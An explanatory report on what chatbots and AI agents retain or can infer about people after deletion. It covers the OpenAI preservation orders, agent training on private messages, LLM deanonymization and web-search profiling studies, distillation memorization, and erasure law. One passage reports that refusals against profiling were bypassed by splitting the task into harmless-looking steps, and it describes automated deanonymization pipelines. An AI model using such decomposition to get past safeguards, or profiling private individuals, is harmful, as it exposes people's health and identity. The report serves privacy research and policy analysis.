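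OpenAI's later answers did not satisfy the judge. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores.

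OpenAI asked for the order to be lifted or narrowed, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he accepted the inference that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The statistical concern is reasonable, since the surviving logs would be misleading if people who delete chats differ from those who don't. But to guard against this, OpenAI had to keep deleted chats from a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case.

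OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue to preserve logs from accounts linked to almost 90 listed web domains, wherever the users are.

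The settlement therefore meant that the court no longer required OpenAI to keep the chats Joan had deleted that summer if she lived in Ireland, but OpenAI still had to keep them if she lived in California. In October 2025, OpenAI described the remaining material as limited data from April to September. Some of this data is older than the order, perhaps because chats that users had deleted in April were still waiting for permanent deletion when the order came in May.

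OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can access this data, that it can use the data only to meet its legal obligations, and that the order did not change anyone's training settings. If so, the order kept Joan's deleted chats in storage without making them available to new models. In *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025), the law firm Duane Morris concludes that courts expect companies to store evidence separately instead of deleting it when it might otherwise be lost. Separate storage also helps protect privacy, because a deleted chat left in the general store could easily end up in the next training set.

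### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. The two sides later disagreed over whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant chats.

OpenAI wanted to search the sample for the publishers' articles. The publishers estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were relevant to that search, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judges considered the other chats relevant too, since they could support OpenAI's defence that its use of the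 articles was fair. The judges thought the smaller sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting use of the logs protected users enough.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to block copied books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as anonymous and recently discovered. The publishers allege that OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before they sued, and used it to check for copied text, according to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). In July, the publishers asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for hiding evidence.

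If that allegation is true, it shows how users can lose control of de-identified copies of their data. A team makes a copy for one purpose, the copy is no longer tied to anyone's account, and users cannot delete it. The allegation doesn't show that OpenAI trained on those copies, but a retention limit can keep a collection out of training only if the company knows the collection exists.

### Keeping private messages out from the start

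An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as sorting someone's email or replying to messages. It needs access to people's conversations with each other, often from long before anyone installed it. If Joan's sister connects an agent to her own messaging account, it may read years of messages in which Joan describes her symptoms. Joan has not agreed to the agent's terms and probably does not know that her sister uses it.

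*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, reports that several global technology companies had planned to train models on data taken from private message services through agents or similar tools. The regulator held talks with the companies before training began, and they committed not to go ahead. It considers such training a serious intrusion into the lives of users and non-users alike, and a breach of the GDPR.

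This helps Joan much more than a right to delete the messages later. To use that right, she would have to discover that her sister uses an agent, identify the company, prove which messages are hers and send a request before the next training run. The company might then have to search for her in a training set or remove something from a model. The protection also covers people who never complain, who are likely to be the great majority.

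The regulator did not name the companies or publish the exact terms of their commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular agent is covered. The agent can still read Joan's messages to do its job, and the company may keep records of what it read. The commitments cover training on private communications, so if her sister copies a message into an ordinary chatbot, the usual chat settings may apply instead. The regulator has also secured commitments from several companies on health data and other sensitive information, but its talks are continuing.

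Regulators could apply the same approach to ordinary chats by requiring companies to ask before they train on them. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* recommends this, along with filtering personal details out of chats by default. Its main argument is that most people never change a default, so not opting out is poor evidence that they agree. OpenAI, however, argues that real conversations make its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Asking first would almost certainly leave it with fewer of them. The companies already train without most business customers' chats, which suggests they could manage with less data, but business users may not ask the same questions as the public.

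Joan can protect her own chats without waiting for a new rule. She can turn training off before her first question and avoid rating the answers, though she can't change the settings on her sister's account. For questions about her illness, she can use Claude's incognito mode or a temporary chat from OpenAI or Google. OpenAI and Google do not train on temporary chats and delete them in most cases, OpenAI after 30 days and Google after 72 hours.

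## What can a model still find out about someone after deletion?

Suppose every organisation that held Joan's forum post has deleted it, including the sites that copied it, the archives and the AI companies. Her phone number may now be safe, but a model might still infer her illness from other things she has written, or find it on a web page she forgot about. A model built with the help of an older one might also inherit something the older model learned from the post.

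### Facts that nobody wrote down

Language models can work out facts about a writer that the text never states. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of this. In one of its examples, a writer complains about waiting to make a hook turn (a right turn from the left-hand lane) on the way to work, mentions a bra size and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. Melbourne is known for hook turns, and from these details together a model can conclude that the writer is a woman of about 45 to 50 who lives there.

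Staab and colleagues tested several models on 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight traits, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time, according to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023). The survey adds that people can make the same deductions, so the main change is that models are faster. Staab and colleagues also found that anonymising the text first gave no effective protection.

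Later systems automate more of the work. AutoProfiler, from 2025, uses four cooperating AI agents to collect sensitive traits from the posts of pseudonymous accounts. Its developers report 85–92% accuracy, according to *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

Deleting Joan's post does little to prevent such inferences, because the model learned the underlying pattern from other patients. Suppose one person in 300 has Crohn's disease, and a certain mix of remarks about diet, drugs and hospital visits is 600 times as common among people who have it as among people who don't. If Joan has made those remarks, the chance that she has the disease rises from 1 in 300 to about 2 in 3. If the model learned this pattern from the posts of 10,000 patients, deleting Joan's removes only one ten-thousandth of the evidence. Differential privacy would not help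 either, because it limits the influence of any single record but preserves patterns that many people share.

A developer could prevent the inference by removing everything about Crohn's disease from the training set, but the model would then be useless to patients. Joan has more control over her remarks about diet and drugs. The model can't infer anything about her unless a user's prompt or a web search supplies those remarks. If she deletes them too, the odds go back towards 1 to 299.

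### From a nickname to a name

Joan may also have written about her illness under a nickname and left those posts online because they don't mention her name. Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI can identify the person behind such an account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, usernames and web addresses, and gave the result to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

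These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than most people who use a nickname. A smaller test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published with parts redacted. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research. The researchers judged nine of the names correct, but they had to check by hand and could not be certain.

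In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A program first picked the 100 accounts most similar to each profile, and language models then compared the candidates in detail. When they set the threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the detailed comparison it found 4.4%, and an older statistical method found 0.1%.

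Deleting some posts can still help, because identification depends heavily on how much a person has written. In a test on Reddit's film forums, researchers split each user's posts into two sets and tried to match them. With 90% of their matches correct, they linked 3.1% of users who mentioned only one film in both sets, but 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

Wrong matches become more common when many of the people being sought are not in the collection at all. Lermen and colleagues calculate the share of proposed matches that are right as

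*πt* / (*πt* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of people who have an account in the collection. The system matches a fraction *t* of them to the right account and a fraction *m* to the wrong one. It also proposes a match for a fraction *f* of the people who have no account there. Suppose *t* is 30% and both *m* and *f* are 1%. If everyone has an account, 97% of the matches are right. If only one person in ten does, 75% are. An employer who used such a system to find out which of its staff wrote about Crohn's disease could easily blame the wrong person.

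With a stricter threshold, the method makes fewer of these errors but finds fewer people. The researchers estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a matching account, the method could find about 9% of those accounts, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct.

### Looking the person up

A chatbot with web search can answer questions about Joan even if it learned nothing about her in training. It turns the user's question into search queries, reads the pages that come back and writes an answer from them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference web search makes. The study gave each system only the names and workplaces of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for three doctoral students who did the same task by hand.

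| Method | Average number of facts per person | Facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without web search | 4 | 0% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 8 | 71% |
| GPT-4o with web search and extra reasoning | 9 | 92% |
| GPT-4o in the researchers' own search agent | 70 | 92% |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% |

Without search, GPT-4o got nothing right, even about published researchers. Search helped some models less than others, and only 3% of the facts DeepSeek V3 gave with search were correct. The study's agent searches in rounds, using what it finds in one to write better queries for the next. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 96 facts per person for less than $3.

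Academics have unusually large public records, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 30 volunteers from varied occupations. The agent found an average of 68 facts about each in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. It worked out one volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth from location tags and restaurant posts, although none of the posts stated these things.

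Defences inside the model worked badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request in its Deep Research mode, but only 3% when the agent split the work into small steps that each looked harmless. Adding an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks blocked at most 7% of any model's attempts at any step. Hidden text on people's own pages, meant to confuse the agent, had almost no effect.

Removing the pages worked better. Chen and colleagues used the agent's reports to help volunteers send erasure requests to websites, which got original pages and their mirrors taken down. When the forum deletes Joan's post, a chatbot that tries to open the page finds nothing, and nobody has to retrain a model. But if a developer removes her diagnosis from the weights and the page stays online, the chatbot can still read it there.

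Delisting also helps, but it probably protects Joan less from an AI agent than from a curious neighbour. It hides a page from searches for her name, which may be all a neighbour tries. An agent can run dozens of searches, and one for her town, her doctor or a phrase she often uses might still return the page. A chatbot might also use a different search index from the one where her page was delisted, and she would have to find out which company runs it.

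A website that blocks AI training may still allow AI search. OpenAI, for instance, uses one crawler to collect training data and another for search results, and a site can use its robots.txt file to block one and allow the other. If Joan's forum blocks only the training crawler, her post stays out of new training crawls, but ChatGPT can still find it.

Cached copies can delay the effect of deletion. A search engine keeps its own copy of a page's text and may go on showing extracts until its crawler revisits the page. Google has a form for reporting pages that have changed or disappeared, which can speed up the removal of old extracts. Copies in web archives last longer, and an agent that finds a dead link can look up the same address in the Wayback Machine.

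It is unclear how often chatbots reveal deleted pages in this way. Chen and colleagues write that AI services often keep and display information after people delete the original posts. But neither of the two cases they describe shows a chatbot revealing a deleted post. One involved university publicity articles that were still searchable, and in the other a chatbot guessed a user's town from an IP address.

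### What an older model can pass on

Suppose a developer trained a model on Joan's post in 2025, deleted the post in 2026, and then used the old model to help train a new one. This is called distillation, where the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that distillation alone gives only limited privacy.

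Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested whether a student model reveals which records its teacher model was trained on. They trained the teachers on half of 11,000 instruction-and-answer examples and the students on the other half. The strongest membership tests still scored between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method, where 0.5 means guessing. These scores reflect small differences across many records. When the tests wrongly flagged 5% of other records, they correctly flagged only about 7% of the teacher's records, on average, in the largest GPT-2 students, so a flag is weak evidence that the teacher was trained on a particular person's record.

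Whether a student model can recite deleted text matters more to her. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Meta that resembles her situation. The researchers trained a teacher model with 12 billion weights on a million passages from FineWeb. They then trained a student with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages to match the probabilities the teacher gave each possible next token. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, the student could recite the next 50 for 706 passages.

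The researchers then removed those 706 passages and trained another student with the same teacher, which had learned from all of them. The new student could reproduce only four passages, none of them among those removed. This is encouraging, but the test counted only exact reproduction of 50 tokens, so a student that had learned Joan's phone number and diagnosis without the surrounding words would have passed.

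Training a student on text the teacher generated was somewhat riskier than training it to match the teacher's probabilities. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher could reproduce but a small model trained in the ordinary way could not, the student trained on generated text could reproduce 50, compared with 18 for the student that matched probabilities. To generate that text, the researchers gave the teacher the opening of each original passage, which a developer could not do with a passage it had deleted.

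Translation models gave a less reassuring result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that students that never saw the original training data directly still memorized more of it than models of the same size trained on it. By one measure, they memorized 57% more. The result may not apply to chatbots, because a translation has to follow its source sentence closely, which may make it easier for a student to copy what its teacher memorized.

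A student model, trained on the outputs of a teacher model, can learn facts that appear nowhere in its training material. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) demonstrates this using points on a plane with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a teacher on all the points, then trained a student on 60% of them, using the teacher's full probabilities for each label. The student got about half of the remaining labels right, compared with a third for guessing, because the probabilities contained enough information about the teacher's internal rule to reconstruct some of the missing labels. Most of the experiments used tiny networks and random data, so they show that this can happen but not how often it exposes real people.

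Developers also generate synthetic text, sometimes to avoid sharing the original records. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues trained a model on film reviews or news articles, had it write new ones, and tried to tell from the new text alone whether the model had been trained on particular records. Their tests scored 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news. A record had to appear eight times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model itself.

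Strange records rarely affected the synthetic text, because the model was unlikely to write anything like them. The most exposed records started like ordinary text and ended with something unusual. Joan's post fits that description fairly well, since it begins with a common question about specialists and includes a phone number. A developer that generates patients' questions from an old model should search the results for names and numbers before training on them.

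In a newer kind of distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher corrects them token by token using a reference answer that the student is not given. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested 15 students trained this way on mathematics, medical questions and programming. Their membership test scored 0.875 on average, compared with 0.614 for the best earlier test on each student. Hiding a doctor's notes from the student would therefore not remove every trace of them. But whoever runs the test must already have the record, and learns only whether the developer used it.

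A developer that builds the new model on the old one's weights takes a different risk, which is that suppressed knowledge may return with further training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed one skill in small models that knew both English and Korean, or several kinds of arithmetic. A little further training brought the skill back quickly. When they instead trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the suppressed one, it learned the skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

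This suggests a developer should suppress Joan's data in the old model and distil that model into fresh weights, instead of continuing to train the old ones. But removing a language or a type of arithmetic is very different from removing one phone number. None of these studies follows a real person's deleted record from a leading model to its successor, so it is uncertain how much today's models inherit.

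### Can Joan have an inference erased?

European law generally treats an inference about an identifiable person as personal data, even if the inference is wrong. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the court extended the special protection for sensitive data to information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, such as the name of someone's partner, which can indicate their sexual orientation. The statement that Joan Pell probably has Crohn's disease would therefore almost certainly count as health data.

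If a company stores that statement in a customer profile, Joan can ask the company to erase it. But a chatbot's inference usually doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and afterwards it may exist only in a stranger's chat history. A company could truthfully tell her that it holds no inference about her health and then produce one the next day.

*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some models are themselves personal data, so people's rights extend to the information inside them. That argument works well for a phone number a model has memorized, but less well for an inference that combines general medical knowledge with clues in the prompt, because only the clues are about Joan. The EDPB's draft test would probably treat such an inference as information about people in general.

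Joan would then have to target the model's answers. VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* notes that if people's rights do not reach the model, the problem shifts to its output. Joan could object to the company producing statements about her health, and the company could add a filter. The filter might recognise her name next to "Crohn's" but miss a user who pastes in posts she wrote under her nickname and asks what illness the writer has.

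Filters can also block too much. In 2024, noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and could not block it without also blocking other information about the person.

Joan may have a stronger claim if the inference is false. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* discusses whether Article 17 of the GDPR covers inaccurate data that AI produces. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, so she could argue that a company breaks the law if it keeps attaching the wrong illness to her name. But she would need to show that the error recurs, and a chatbot's answers can change with the wording of the question.

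In California, personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that businesses must disclose such inferences on request, even those they generated internally. The right to deletion is narrower. SB 923 widens it from January 2027, but whether it will then cover a business's own inferences may be disputed.

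The person who asks the question may also have legal duties. The GDPR applies to an employer who asks a chatbot which job applicants seem to be ill, though not to a neighbour who looks Joan up purely out of curiosity. The employer would need an exception to the ban on using health data, and could break disability discrimination law by rejecting an applicant because of the answer. These rules apply even if the model inferred the illness and nobody had a record of it to delete.
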